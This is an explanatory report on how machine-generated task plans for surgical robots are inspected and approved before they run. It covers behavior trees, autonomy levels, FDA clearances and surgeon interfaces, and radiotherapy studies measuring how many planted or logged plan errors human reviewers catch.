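# Checking Machine-Generated Task Plans for Surgical Robots Before They Run

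## What a surgical task plan is and how software generates one

A surgical robot is a machine that holds and moves instruments during an operation. Most such robots leave every decision to a person. On the da Vinci system, for example, a surgeon controls the camera and instruments from a console (Nordqvist, 2026, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*). A smaller group carries out part of the operation without a person working the controls, following a plan made for the individual patient. Robodoc, which entered orthopedic surgery in 1992, made pre-planned bone cuts for hip replacements, and similar robots now exist for knee replacement, prostate biopsy and hair transplantation. Radiotherapy machines, which treat without an incision, also follow a plan for each patient. Software generates much of the content of these plans, and a clinician, a program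 or both check the result before the machine moves.

What a check can establish depends on what is in the plan.

### Steps, anatomy and motion

In an operating room, "plan" can refer to at least three things. A task plan is the ordered or branching set of steps the robot is to carry out. An anatomical plan specifies where to cut, or what dose of radiation each region should receive. A motion path is the exact route the instrument takes through space. In a knee replacement, the anatomical plan gives the position and angle of each bone cut. The task plan orders the cuts and other steps, such as locating the bone and withdrawing the saw. The motion path is the series of positions the blade travels through. An error in one can leave the other two intact. For example, if the anatomical plan is wrong, a robot can cut in the wrong place even though it makes the cuts in the correct order and along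 an accurate path.

The smallest unit of a task plan is the primitive action, a step that the robot can execute directly, such as grasp, move or cut. Each primitive action has preconditions, which must be true before it can start, and effects, which it makes true. In 2025 a Johns Hopkins robot called SRT-H completed gallbladder removal on eight gallbladders outside the body, as a sequence of 17 tasks that included identifying ducts and arteries, placing clips and cutting. For the step "cut the cystic duct" (the tube through which the gallbladder drains), reasonable preconditions are that clips close the duct on both sides of the cutting point and that the robot is holding scissors, and the effect is that the duct is divided.

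Planning software commonly stores the situation as a set of facts, *s*. An action *a* may start if *s* contains all its preconditions, or pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*. Afterwards the situation is

*s*′ = (*s* ∖ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

which means that the facts the action makes false drop out and the facts it makes true come in. Cutting deletes "duct intact" and adds "duct divided". A person or a program can work through a whole plan like this, one action at a time, and see whether each step can start and whether the goal holds at the end.

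The software plans with symbols. It can record "cystic duct clipped" as true when the clips are actually on the common bile duct, a neighboring tube that the surgeon must not cut. Engineers call the link between a symbol and the real object grounding, and changing the order of the steps cannot fix an error in it.

### Behavior trees

A plain list of actions can't specify what should happen when a step fails. Early systems such as Robodoc used scripting languages for their task sequences. Some robotics groups now use behavior trees, a notation developed in the video game industry to control computer-run characters. In *Behavior Trees as a Representation for Medical Procedures*, Hannaford, Bly and colleagues (2018) proposed the notation for medicine because a machine can execute it and a person can read it.

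The leaves of the tree are actions or tests, and the inner nodes determine which leaf runs next. The root sends a signal, called a tick, down to the leaves at a regular rate, and each node returns a value to the node above it. Hannaford and colleagues use only success and failure. Robot controllers usually need a third value, running, to make the parent node wait, because a physical action can last for hundreds of ticks.

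Four kinds of inner node do most of the work:

- A Sequence runs its children from left to right and returns success only if all of them succeed. At the first failure it stops and returns failure.
- A Selector tries its children in a fixed order and returns success as soon as one succeeds. It fails only if they all fail.
- A Parallel node runs its children concurrently and returns success if a large enough fraction of them succeed. With three children and a threshold of one half, two successes are enough, so a "success" from this node can hide a failure underneath.
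- A Decorator has a single child and changes how it runs, typically by repeating it until some condition holds.

Hannaford and colleagues drew a tree for taking blood, based on a World Health Organization guideline, that shows how these values pass from one node to the next. A Selector covers the search for a suitable vein, trying the second arm only if the first has none. If neither arm has one, the Selector fails, the Sequence above it fails, and the procedure ends before anyone inserts a needle.

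These rules are simple, but a diagram can still mislead someone who does not know them well. Hannaford and colleagues drew a tree for an emergency airway in which a Parallel node covers two branches. One branch tries increasingly invasive ways of getting air into the patient. The other monitors blood oxygen and goes straight to a surgical airway if the level falls too low. Starting the surgical airway does not stop the first branch, because the notation has no explicit interrupt, but a clinician could easily assume that it does. Hannaford and colleagues list the missing interrupt among the notation's limitations and expect that clinicians would need some training to read the trees properly.

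A leaf can be as small as tying a knot or as large as a biopsy, which could have its own tree. Everything inside a leaf is ordinary program code, so the amount of detail open to inspection in the tree depends on where the engineer stopped dividing the task.

### A tree for removing tumor residue

*Semi-Automation in Image-guided Robotic Brain Surgery* (Hu, 2017) describes what was, as far as Hu knew, the first medical robot controlled by a behavior tree. When a surgeon removes the bulk of a malignant brain tumor by hand, it leaves a cavity up to the size of a ping-pong ball, usually with some tumor still on the wall. A fluorescent marker can make this residue visible, but the glow is so weak that the camera needs a long exposure, and treating the residue by hand becomes tedious or close to impossible. Hu built the robot to remove the residue under the surgeon's supervision.

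The experiments used a phantom, a paper bowl about 7 mm deep with a photograph of a brain pasted inside. Lotion mixed with green fluorescent powder served as the tumor. A research robot, the RAVEN II, held a suction tube and an endoscope 1.6 mm wide.

The tree has 13 action leaves. Those on its main branch run roughly as follows.

The robot first scans the cavity, taking 49 images on a 7-by-7 grid with 4 mm between positions. The next leaf builds a 3D model by matching features between overlapping images and triangulating their positions, which gives a cloud of about 1,000 points. A third leaf locates the residue by picking out the fluorescent pixels, following the line of sight from each one to the modeled surface, and merging the results into patches with an outline. Another leaf smooths the outline.

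Next, to generate a path, a Selector chooses between a planner for small patches and planners for big ones. If a single position of the suction tool covers at least 95 percent of a small patch, the path is one point at the patch's center. Otherwise, the tool visits the points of the outline. For a big patch, a Parallel node starts three planners, which generate a zigzag, a set of shrinking contours and a mixture of the two. The surgeon selects one path for the robot to execute. Finally, a check leaf inspects a new endoscope image for remaining residue.

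Leaves pass data to each other through a shared store, which Hu calls the blackboard. The location leaf writes the outline there and the planners read it. The preconditions are mostly implicit in these reads and writes. Executing a path requires a selected path on the blackboard, and selecting one requires that a planner has written it. Execution is meant to leave the wall clean, and the check leaf exists because it may not.

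Hu also added a new kind of node, the Recovery node, to handle failures. It has exactly two children, the main procedure and a recovery procedure, and returns success only if the main procedure does. When the main procedure fails, the recovery procedure clears all generated paths from the blackboard and brings the robot to a known safe region, and then the main procedure starts again. The node returns failure after a fixed number of repetitions, *C*, or if the recovery itself fails. Because the old paths are gone, the robot has to scan again and the surgeon has to choose again, even if the surgeon had already approved a path.

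One full pass took about six minutes, including 196 seconds for scanning, 136 for execution and about one for generating the paths. An engineer can study the tree for months before any operation, but the software generates the paths only when the cavity is open and the surgeon is waiting. A knee robot that plans from a CT scan made beforehand leaves more time for inspection.

### Geometric, logical and language-model planners

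Hu wrote the tree by hand, and it is the same for every patient. For each case, software generates only the geometry that fills some of the tree's leaves. This is a fairly modest form of machine planning, and it makes a particular kind of error.

A geometric planner computes positions from a model of the patient's anatomy. Hu's planner projects each patch of residue onto a flat plane, draws a path there, and projects the path back onto the curved wall with no more than 1 mm between neighboring points. The spacing between passes is √(*A*/π), where *A* is the area that the tool clears in one position. That is simply the radius of the cleared circle, or 1.5 mm for a tool that clears a circle 3 mm across. To judge how ragged a patch is, the planner computes its circularity,

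*f* = 4π × area / perimeter²,

which equals 1 for a circle and falls toward 0 as the edge becomes more jagged. The mixed pattern follows the outline inward until the remaining shape is round enough by this measure and then covers the rest, with a zigzag if it is still large. The patterns are not medically equivalent. On an irregular patch the zigzag removed some healthy tissue and missed some tumor at the edges, while the other two followed the outline exactly. They were slower to compute, and for long narrow shapes they can turn out to be the same path.

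Logical search plans a sequence of steps without modeling shapes. The program receives the starting facts, a goal, and a library of actions with their preconditions and effects, and it searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to the goal. Given the goal "duct divided", it could work backward from cutting to clipping and from clipping to exposing the duct. If the search program is correct, each step's listed preconditions will be met when that step begins. Errors then come from the library. If the library doesn't list clipping as a precondition of cutting, the shortest plan cuts an unclipped duct and is still valid under the library's rules.

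A language model generates the steps as text from a request in ordinary words. It can produce a plan for a situation that no engineer described in advance, but the way it generates text doesn't guarantee that the steps fit together.

Hannaford and colleagues contrasted behavior trees with medical procedures that a robot acquires by machine learning, which they believed even experts cannot understand. This seems right for a network that turns camera images directly into movements, since it may leave no written plan to inspect. It is less convincing for a language model that writes out a behavior tree, because the tree is as readable as one written by a person, even if nobody knows why the model put the steps in that order.

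### How much the robots in hospitals plan

How far any of this has reached patients depends on how autonomous surgical robots are. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) sorted the surgical robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) into five levels of autonomy, not counting Level 0, which they define as surgery without a robot.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Cleared robots, December 2023 |
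|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Steadies, guides or limits the surgeon's movements | Controls every movement directly | 42 |
| 2. Task autonomy | Executes a preprogrammed action | Selects the action and supplies the information it needs | 4 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Generates several strategies for this patient and executes the approved one | Selects or revises a strategy | 3 |
| 4. High-level autonomy | Generates plans, selects the best, executes it and makes minor updates | Approves the plan and supervises | 0 |
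| 5. Full autonomy | Plans and operates without approval | May intervene, but the robot does not depend on it | 0 |

For plan checking, the important distinction is between Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3 the surgeon can compare alternative plans and change them, whereas at Level 4 the surgeon receives one plan, already selected, and can only approve or reject it before the operation. By these definitions, Hu's laboratory system would belong at Level 3 because it offers a choice of paths.

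The three cleared robots at Level 3 were TSolution One, which mills bone for hip and knee implants; the Mona Lisa 2.0, for prostate biopsy; and the ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles. All three had clinical testing data, compared with 19 of the 49 robots overall. Lee and colleagues excluded robotic radiotherapy because it needs no incision, so the table undercounts machines that execute a plan for an individual patient. They also observe that current robots at Levels 2 and 3 limit risk by having the surgeon review and decide what the robot will do. These products therefore already rely on human approval as a safety measure, however effective it proves to be.

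Papers disagree about how to assign the levels. *Surgery 4.0*, a paper from August 2026, puts active bone milling at Level 4 because the robot removes the bone as a programmed sequence once the surgeon has validated the plan. Lee and colleagues put the same kind of machine at Level 3. They seem to disagree about whether execution or planning should decide the level, and planning is the more useful criterion for this report.

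The FDA has cleared more robots since that count. The most relevant is mBôs, a knee replacement robot from Monogram Technologies. Becker's reported the clearance in *Monogram earns FDA nod for knee replacement robot*, based on a company release of March 17, 2025. A copy of the FDA summary at Innolitics describes a robotic arm with a built-in saw, a foot pedal and case-planning software that replaces manual template planning for the thigh and shin bones. Zimmer Biomet has since acquired Monogram. In October 2025, Zimmer Biomet (2025) called the cleared version "semi-autonomous" and announced that a "surgeon-guided fully autonomous" version was in clinical trials. These are the company's terms and do not correspond directly to the levels above. According to MedTech Dive, the company planned to launch the semi-autonomous robot with its own implants in 2027 and the fully autonomous one in late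 2027 or early 2028. On November 6, 2026, Zimmer Biomet (2026) announced a product category called Surgeon-Guided Autonomy, which is not itself an FDA clearance.

Other clearances from late 2025 are less significant. Zimmer Biomet's updated ROSA knee robot received clearance in November, with what the company's release that month calls customized intelligent surgical planning. In December the FDA cleared Medtronic's Hugo and CMR Surgical's Versius Plus, according to MedTech Dive's roundup of new surgical robots. Surgeons operate both soft-tissue systems from a console, which would make them Level 1. No one appears to have repeated the full count. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, still uses the 2023 figures and reports no Level 4 or Level 5 device in clinical use.

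### Four questions for an inspection

Before the robot moves, a human or automatic inspector can check the finished plan by answering four questions about it, which require different kinds of evidence.

A program can check whether a plan is well formed without any knowledge of the brain. In Hu's tree, a Recovery node must have exactly two children, and every leaf must name an action that the robot has.

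Whether a plan can run and reach its goal depends partly on the order of its steps. If someone moved the execute leaf in front of the select leaf, the tree would still be well formed, but the robot would find no selected path on the blackboard. Some defects of this kind are hard to see. Read literally, Hu's pseudocode for the Recovery node adds one to its counter every time it calls the recovery branch. A recovery that needs several calls would then use up several of the *C* repetitions, and the node could stop retrying earlier than its designer intended.

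One check is whether the plan obeys stated rules, such as that the robot must not treat tissue before the surgeon has approved the path. Hu's tree satisfies this rule because a Sequence does not start the execute leaf until the select leaf has returned success. But Hannaford and colleagues point out, as an advantage, that engineers could later put an automated function in the select leaf, which would remove the surgeon without changing the tree's shape. A rule that only requires "select" to succeed would still hold, so the rule has to specify that a person makes the selection.

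A plan has to be right for the particular patient. Hu ran ten consecutive trials with the same tree, and seven succeeded. In one of the other three, some residue remained. In another, the robot missed the smaller of two patches, and in the third, the tool bumped into the phantom. Hu argues that the first two were not total failures because another pass could remove what was left, which is fair as long as the surrounding tissue is unharmed. That argument does not cover the collision. Because the tree was the same every time, inspecting its structure could not have shown which trials would fail. Hu attributes the failures mainly to inaccurate 3D models. In a separate measurement, a test dot 6.35 mm across measured 7.23 mm on average in the reconstruction, which makes its area about 30 percent too large. A robot that perfectly followed a path over that model would remove healthy tissue all the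 way around the target.

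## What the surgeon sees and approves

In Hu's experiments, the person at the terminal was the last one who could have stopped the robot from following an oversized outline. That person's chance of noticing the error depends on what the terminal displayed and what kind of decision the system required.

"Approval" can refer to at least three acts. A surgeon may choose one of several finished plans, edit a plan (for example, by moving the boundary of the area to cut), or accept or reject a single proposal. Each act requires different information. A surgeon choosing between plans needs to know how they differ, and may never look at what they have in common. A surgeon editing a plan needs to see it laid over the patient's anatomy. A surgeon reviewing a single proposal has nothing to compare it with, and may know that rejecting it will keep the patient under anesthesia longer.

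STAR (the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot), a research robot that sews bowel, comes close to pure single-plan approval. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (Rivero-Moreno, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) reports that the surgeon exposes the tissue edges by hand, software plans the stitches from the tissue's thickness and structure, and the robot sews once the operator gives the go-ahead. In Hu's system, the surgeon chooses among plans. With most robots already in hospitals, the surgeon can edit the plan and then gives some form of final permission.

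### Choosing a path by its numbers

For a large patch of tumor residue, Hu's planner offers up to three paths. For each path, the terminal lists the number of via-points (the intermediate positions the tool passes through), the number of times the tool has to lift off, and an estimated execution time. The surgeon types in a choice.

The time estimate is roughly proportional to the number of via-points, so both figures rank the paths in about the same order. The number of via-points mostly reflects path length, because a longer path needs more of these closely spaced points. In effect, the surgeon is comparing only how long each path is and how often the tool leaves the tissue.

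Both can affect safety. A long path gives the tissue more time to shift, and every time the tool lifts off, it has to approach the brain again. But a short time estimate is weak evidence that a plan is good, since a path can be short because it leaves tumor behind. Hu's dissertation argues for slow removal, because the suction then works more thoroughly, an accidental contact does less damage, and the surgeon has time to stop the robot with a foot pedal.

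The terminal does not show how much healthy tissue each path would remove or how much tumor it would miss, which is the medical trade-off between them. The planner has most of the information it would need to estimate both, since it has the outline of the patch and the area the tool clears. It already calculates coverage for small patches, but Hu does not include the result among the displayed figures. The terminal also does not show the distance to the nearest blood vessel, which the planner could not calculate because its only inputs are the outline, the surface of the cavity and the tool's area.

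A coverage figure would help a surgeon choose between the paths, but it would not expose an error in the outline. For Hu's test dot, a path that covered exactly 100 percent of the reconstructed outline would also have covered about 9.4 mm² outside the real dot. The robot can correct some of this while it works by moving its target points back inside the glow visible through the endoscope. But before it starts, all three paths share the same faulty outline, so comparing them can't reveal the error, and the surgeon might mistake their agreement for confirmation.

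A surgeon might also want to know how each pattern had performed before. In Hu's ten trials, for example, five used the mixed pattern on at least one patch, and all three failures were among those five. If the failures had fallen at random, that would happen one time in twelve. This is weak evidence against the pattern, since the patch that the robot missed apparently had a small-patch path and Hu mainly blames the 3D model. Such a record would still be useful to a surgeon choosing a pattern.

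Hu planned a graphical interface that would draw the path on the 3D model and let the surgeon mark zones the robot must not treat. The surgeon could then edit plans as well as choose between them. The zones would depend on the accuracy of the model, however, so a reconstruction error could displace them along with the outline. Hu also suggested extending each node of the behavior tree to report how likely it is to fail and how serious the failure would be. Both measures seem like better guides to safety than a count of via-points.

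### Approval on bone-milling and biopsy robots

The surgeon does much of the planning for TSolution One, the bone-milling robot for hip and knee replacement. The FDA text copied by Innolitics describes a workstation, TPLAN, that "aids a surgeon" in positioning the implant relative to a 3D model of the patient's bones, and a separate unit with a robotic arm, TCAT, that carries out the plan. According to ORTHOWORLD's *THINK Surgical Gains FDA Clearance for Robotic Knee Replacement*, TPLAN builds the model from a CT scan, and the surgeon picks an implant from a library and places it along the axes of the bone using anatomical landmarks.

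Lee and colleagues summarize the same product as planning software that designs a procedure tailored to the patient, but the FDA text and the trade report both suggest that the surgeon positions the implant in the plan. If so, the surgeon's final approval is partly a review of his or her own work, rather than a review of a position the software proposed. The surgeon then knows exactly what the plan is meant to achieve, but may be slow to question a landmark that he or she placed.

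An error in an approved plan is hard to stop later. Rivero-Moreno and colleagues point out that TSolution One cannot distinguish types of tissue and just executes the scheduled cuts. The surgeon's remaining safeguard is to watch the monitor and the cutting tool while the robot works.

The Mona Lisa 2.0, a robot for prostate biopsy, splits the physician's permission into smaller steps. According to the manufacturer's description in the FDA's December 2021 clearance file, the physician marks the top and bottom of the prostate, and the robot moves an ultrasound probe between those limits to build a 3D image. The physician can then refine the image by confirming the location of the suspected tumor, the contour of the gland and other anatomical markers. The software can also align an earlier MRI scan with the ultrasound. Once the targets are set, the robot points a needle guide at each one, and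 the physician inserts the needle by hand.

This lets the physician edit the plan and physically control whether it is carried out. Priora's *Prostate biopsy*, a clinic's web page, quotes a doctor who says that users can add, modify or remove targets immediately before the procedure. Nothing enters the patient until the physician inserts the needle, so the physician can stop before each insertion. The physician can also mark on the live image where the needle went. If that is far from the planned location, the robot can adjust the guide for another attempt. A milling robot cannot retry in this way because it cannot replace bone it has removed.

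Manual insertion does not protect against every error, though. If the MRI and the ultrasound are misaligned, the guide can accurately direct the needle to the wrong part of the prostate, and the physician would have to notice the misalignment on the images.

A biopsy robot's autonomy level is a poor guide to what its user approves. Lee and colleagues put the Mona Lisa at Level 3 because it proposes a biopsy plan for the individual patient. *Toward autonomous robotic prostate biopsy* describes PROST, a research prototype that also plans an entry point and positions a needle guide, but puts it at Level 1 on a similar scale because human and device share decisions and actions. With both robots, the user confirms the target and inserts the needle.

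### From drawing a plan to correcting one

AquaBeam removes excess prostate tissue with a high-pressure jet of salt water. Innolitics' *AQUABEAM System*, a copy of the FDA's 2017 summary, describes how the surgeon prepares the cut. A planning unit displays live ultrasound, on which the surgeon identifies landmarks such as the bladder neck. The surgeon then sets the angles, width and depth of the cut. The planning unit sends these settings to the console, and the surgeon presses a foot pedal to start the jet. In a letter about Medicare coverage, the manufacturer, PROCEPT BioRobotics (2022), explained that the planned cut should avoid the bladder neck, the ejaculatory ducts and the urinary sphincter.

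The surgeon draws the plan on this machine, but its successor, HYDROS, can draw much of it automatically. The manufacturer's comparison of the two systems, published by FDA (2024) with the HYDROS clearance, describes an optional feature called FirstAssist AI. In the cross-sectional view, it supplies the position of the nozzle and the boundary of the prostate. In the lengthwise view, it places four landmarks: the start of treatment, the bladder neck, the middle of the prostate and the end of treatment. The surgeon can adjust them.

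On AquaBeam, the surgeon had to place landmarks to have a plan. With the FirstAssist AI option switched on, the surgeon starts with a complete set of four. If the surgeon moves none of them, the record would look the same whether the surgeon had examined all four carefully or barely looked. This makes automation bias possible, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny.

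The comparison lists two other changes to the surgeon's control. With AquaBeam, the surgeon and support staff shared one monitor, and the surgeon authorized treatment with the "+" button on the motor unit. HYDROS has separate monitors and allows authorization only on the surgeon's. This makes it more likely that the right person gives permission, but it doesn't ensure that the person has studied the contour carefully.

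The other change limits what the surgeon can edit. Both machines have a protection zone around the verumontanum, a small mound in the urethra where the ejaculatory ducts open. AquaBeam users could change the zone's default orientation in the cross-sectional view. HYDROS users can't, although they can still change its length. This prevents a surgeon from rotating the zone away from the tissue it should protect, but also from correcting the default for a patient whose anatomy doesn't fit it.

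The automated part has continued to grow. The FDA issued a clearance on October 10, 2025 (FDA, 2025), which, according to Innolitics, covered an updated AI model for the same landmarks. On July 9, 2026, the agency cleared a version with changes to the water jet and more automated registration (the alignment of images and equipment). The device passed simulated use, cadaver, electromagnetic, software and cybersecurity tests, according to the agency's summary (FDA, 2026). The summary does not report how often surgeons moved a landmark or how often they should have.

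Clinical trials don't fill this gap. The trial behind AquaBeam's original clearance randomly assigned 181 men to the water jet or to the standard operation, in which a surgeon removes the tissue through the urethra. At three months, 25 percent of the water-jet group had complications as the trial defined them, compared with 40 percent of the other group. This is good evidence for the procedure as a whole, including the surgeon's planning. But the trial did not distinguish plans that were initially right from plans a surgeon had corrected, and it took place before the software proposed any landmarks.

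### Why a changed plan is not an error found

Counting how often surgeons change what the software proposes would be one way to measure a review, but the result would be difficult to interpret. The count would be easy to collect in orthopedics, because the planning software could store both the proposed implant position and the final one.

Suppose that a share *e* of the proposed plans contain an important error. The surgeon changes a share *d* of those faulty plans, and also changes a share *p* of the sound ones out of preference. The overall change rate is then

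*c* = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *p*.

A hospital could easily measure *c*. The quantity that matters for safety is closer to *d*, and *c* alone does not determine it.

A surgeon who changes more plans does not necessarily catch more errors. In a hypothetical example, two surgeons each review 100 plans, 10 of them faulty. The first changes 8 faulty plans and no sound ones, for a change rate of 8 percent. The second changes 2 faulty plans and 38 sound ones, for a change rate of 40 percent.

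The preference term is probably large in knee replacement. Surgeons disagree about whether to align the new joint to a standard straight axis or to the patient's own anatomy, and a surgeon may alter a safe plan to suit one approach. Even *d* overstates the number of errors found. A surgeon might tilt an implant by a degree out of habit and not notice that the software had placed a landmark on the wrong part of the bone. The plan would then count as changed even though the error remained.

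A low change rate is just as ambiguous. If surgeons adjust fewer landmarks after a software update, the software may have improved, or the surgeons may have come to trust it too much. To tell which, researchers need plans with known errors, which they have either inserted themselves or had independent experts label in advance.

Change records can still help find faults in the software. If many surgeons, working separately, move the same landmark in the same direction, the software is probably misplacing it. Recording the reason for each change would also help to distinguish corrections from preferences.

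### Does a readable plan make an auditable plan?

So far the surgeon has been looking at positions and contours. Supporters of behavior trees argue that the surgeon can also inspect the order of the steps. Hannaford and colleagues look forward to medical robots whose treatment plan is "understandable and auditable by human experts." The argument depends on three claims: that a tree made from a few types of node is easy to read, that experts can audit a plan they can read, and that an audit finds the errors that matter. Hannaford and colleagues argue for readability at some length but mostly assume that the audit is valuable.

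Behavior trees are arguably easy to read. Sequence, Selector and Parallel nodes cover most of what a procedure needs, and the same nodes can combine single steps or whole procedures. Trees can also include rules that flowcharts handle awkwardly. When Hannaford and colleagues converted a published emergency airway flowchart into a tree, the instruction for falling blood oxygen got its own branch. In the flowchart, it was in a box off to the side, outside the flow of arrows.

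But a reader can know what each node does without seeing what a combination of them will do. Hannaford and colleagues give a recipe for converting an "if-then-else" step from a flowchart into a tree. In what looks like a direct translation, the top node is a Selector. Its left child is a Sequence that tests the condition and then performs the "then" action, and its right child performs the "else" action.

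Under an invented rule, a patient with low calcium is given calcium, and any other patient is sent home. If the test finds low calcium but nobody can get a line into a vein to give it, the Sequence returns failure. The Selector then tries its next child, which sends the patient home. The flowchart would never send a patient with low calcium home. The fix is to give the tree's right-hand branch its own test that calcium is not low. A clinician could read every label on the original tree correctly and still miss the need for this test, because the mistake comes from how the Selector treats a failed action.

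The largest example in the paper has 47 leaves and covers calcium management in children after thyroid removal. The original flowchart repeats the instruction to check calcium at many points, sometimes every six hours and sometimes after two. Hannaford and colleagues moved this monitoring into its own branch under a Parallel node and added a variable, Tca, for the time between tests. Other parts of the tree can change Tca as the patient's condition changes.

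This simplifies the drawing but makes the behavior harder to follow. To find out when the next test is due, a reader has to locate every leaf that can change Tca and work out which one ran last. Hannaford and colleagues also split the tree into four smaller trees and a top-level one, purely for graphical convenience. Because the interrupt is missing, nothing in the tree explicitly stops the other branches when a patient meets the criteria for discharge or intensive care. On a literal reading of the tree, the calcium checks could continue after a child has gone home.

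Hannaford and colleagues concede that behavior trees require training and that flowcharts are more familiar. They would not put a behavior tree on an emergency room wall as a quick reference. They describe the medical use of trees as "still conceptual," and their paper converts procedures into trees without testing whether people read them correctly. A useful experiment would give clinicians the same procedure as a tree, a flowchart and a state machine (a diagram of possible situations and the transitions between them), then ask them to predict what happens next in difficult cases, such as a failed action.

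Even a tree that is easy to read can have too many possible runs for an auditor to follow each one. For example, a Sequence of 23 Selectors with two leaves each has only 46 leaves, but each Selector can succeed in two ways, so the whole tree can succeed in 2²³ ways, or about 8.4 million. The advantage of a tree is that the auditor can instead inspect each Selector separately and then inspect how they fit together.

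That reply works if the branches are independent. Tca and the shared blackboard in Hu's system both make branches depend on each other. An auditor who checks such branches one at a time can approve them all and still miss an error in the data passed between them. Readability helps most when the designer has kept shared data to a minimum, and having few node types does not guarantee that.

An auditor also needs a standard to compare the plan with. Published procedures exist for the blood-draw and calcium trees, so an expert can check whether each tree follows its procedure. Hannaford and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether the procedures are appropriate, so a tree could follow its procedure exactly and still be medically inappropriate. There is no published procedure for a tumor outline computed a minute ago, so the standard has to come from the patient's anatomy.

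In Hu's system, the surgeon approves a path, and a readable tree doesn't help the surgeon judge whether that path is in the right place. Readability is still useful because people have to be able to read a plan to audit it. It mainly helps those who design and review the procedure in advance.

### What regulators expect from the review

Approval has a legal and regulatory function as well as a technical one. Lee and colleagues think relying on the surgeon's review may be enough for robots now on the market but may not be for more autonomous ones.

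According to Lee and colleagues, the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" since 2015, to emphasize that the systems it has cleared have no autonomy and need the surgeon's direct and continuous control. On that definition, the surgeon is entirely responsible for the safety of the procedure. The definition fits a da Vinci well but fits TSolution One badly, because TSolution One mills bone while the surgeon watches. The surgeon can stop the machine, but that is a much weaker form of control than moving the instrument.

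The FDA does not necessarily require a test of the surgeon's review either. Of the 49 robots that Lee and colleagues counted, 44 came through the 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer uses non-clinical testing to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. AquaBeam was one of five that used the De Novo pathway, for devices with no such predecessor, so the FDA wrote specific requirements for it, which Innolitics reproduces. They include clinical and animal testing, measurements of the jet's accuracy, and training for physicians in how to override or stop the cut, but no test of whether a surgeon notices a badly placed contour.

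Later versions can then build on earlier ones. The 2024 HYDROS file used AquaBeam, which had no AI planning, as its point of comparison. The 2026 file used the 2024 HYDROS, which already included AI planning. Each step was modest, but together they shifted the surgeon's task from placing landmarks to correcting them. This resembles what Lee and colleagues call predicate creep, in which repeated changes between clearances can add up to a much more complex device. They classed AquaBeam at Level 2. HYDROS with FirstAssist AI switched on is arguably closer to Level 3, because the software proposes part of the plan for each patient.

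Lee and colleagues report speculation that the FDA might put Level 4 and 5 robots in its highest risk class, which requires the most demanding form of approval. They also raise the question of whether the FDA has jurisdiction, since a robot that makes its own decisions might count as practicing medicine, and regulating medical practice is more the role of medical societies than of the FDA. Regulators can avoid that question as long as a surgeon signs off on every plan, so they have a reason to keep the approval step regardless of how many errors it catches.

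International guidance does not settle how good the review has to be. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes safety standards for electrical equipment, defines degrees of autonomy for medical devices in its technical report IEC TR 60601-4-1. Lee and colleagues criticize the report for concentrating on technical measures and neglecting the interaction between people and robots, which would determine the quality of an approval.

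Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias. A screen with only a path length and an "accept" button would be hard to reconcile with these requirements, because it would give the surgeon little to interpret. However, Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch.

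## How many plan errors human reviewers catch

Manufacturers of surgical robots don't appear to have published how many plan errors their users catch. Radiotherapy researchers have studied the question for more than a decade, and their results are the best available guide to how many errors clinicians can catch before approving a plan.

### Why the evidence comes from radiotherapy

Radiotherapy resembles surgery in which a robot follows a plan. Software uses a patient's CT scan to produce a plan with outlines of the tumor and nearby organs, the dose for each, and the machine settings that should deliver it. A physician and a medical physicist, a specialist in radiation dose and equipment, review the plan before a machine carries it out. Many departments also log their errors and near misses, so researchers have realistic mistakes to plant in test plans.

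The closest surgical parallel is a bone-milling robot that works from a CT scan, because there a clinician also looks at a computed shape laid over an image of the patient and decides whether the robot should follow it.

The comparison has limits. A radiotherapy plan consists mostly of geometry and dose, so the catch rates are weak evidence of whether a clinician would notice a missing step or a badly placed Selector in a behavior tree. The physicist usually works at a desk before treatment starts, whereas the surgeon in Hu's system chooses a path while the patient's brain is exposed. The physicist is also a second person checking someone else's work, and for many surgical robots nobody has that job. Radiotherapy often takes several weeks of sessions, so a check in the first week can still limit the harm from an error, but bone milling leaves no similar chance.

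Most of these differences suggest that reviewers in an operating room would do worse, although being able to look at the actual tissue may help the surgeon.

### Planted errors and logged errors

The most direct way to measure how well reviewers catch errors is to plant some and count how many they find. Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, put 17 errors into six mock patient charts, choosing the errors from incident logs for their frequency and severity. Eight physicists reviewed the charts as they would before a real treatment, with at least six reviewing each chart. In 113 chances to catch an error, they succeeded 67 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 58 to 75 percent).

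The detection rate varied with the type of error. Physicists caught 92 percent of errors where the planned dose differed from the prescribed dose, 38 percent where the isocenter (the point the beams rotate around) was in the wrong place in the planning system, and 0 percent where the plan used the wrong CT scan. The confidence interval for the CT scan result is 0 to 39 percent, which implies only about six reviews, so the true rate may well be above zero.

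Still, the pattern makes sense. A physicist can find a dose error by comparing two numbers, but a plan built on the wrong scan may contain no contradictions, and the reviewer has to question the scan itself to find the error. Plans for surgical robots can contain the same kind of grounding error.

Mock charts may make reviewers look better at finding errors than they are. These charts had almost three errors each, which gives a reviewer a good reason to keep looking. Johnson, Schubert and colleagues point out in *Simulated Error Training for the Physics Plan and Chart Review* that in ordinary work a physicist may check several plans before meeting a significant problem.

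Incident logs give a lower figure. Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, examined 356 potentially severe or critical near misses that arose before the physics review. They judged that the review caught or could have caught 180 of them, or 51 percent. Of those 180, 125 went through the review, and the physicists caught 47 of the 125, or 38 percent.

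The true rate could be higher than 38 percent, because physicists may fix some mistakes during review without logging them, or lower, because the log can't include errors that nobody noticed.

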